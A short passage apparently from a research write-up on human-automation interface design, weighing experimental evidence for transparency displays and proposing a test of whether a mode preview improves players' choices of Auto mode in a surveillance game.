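The experiments support some parts of this design better than others. Stating the reasons and uncertainties behind a plan has helped people judge it, though not every time. Feary's test with airline pilots supports displays that name what the machine is doing instead of its method of control. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype vehicle interface with the dashed line that becomes solid, and Hector has working versions of the planned path and the cancel button. Designers have built these features, but that isn't evidence that the features improve anyone's choice of mode.

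The preview is only a proposal. Sherry and colleagues suggested a similar preview for VNAV but reported no test of it. None of the agent transparency experiments described here compared people's choices of command mode with and without a preview.

Researchers could run that test in the surveillance game by giving half the players the preview and recording whether each switch into or out of Auto suited the situation. If the preview works as the best display did in Mercado's experiment, players will use Auto more when it suits the mission and less when it doesn't, so their total time in Auto may hardly change.
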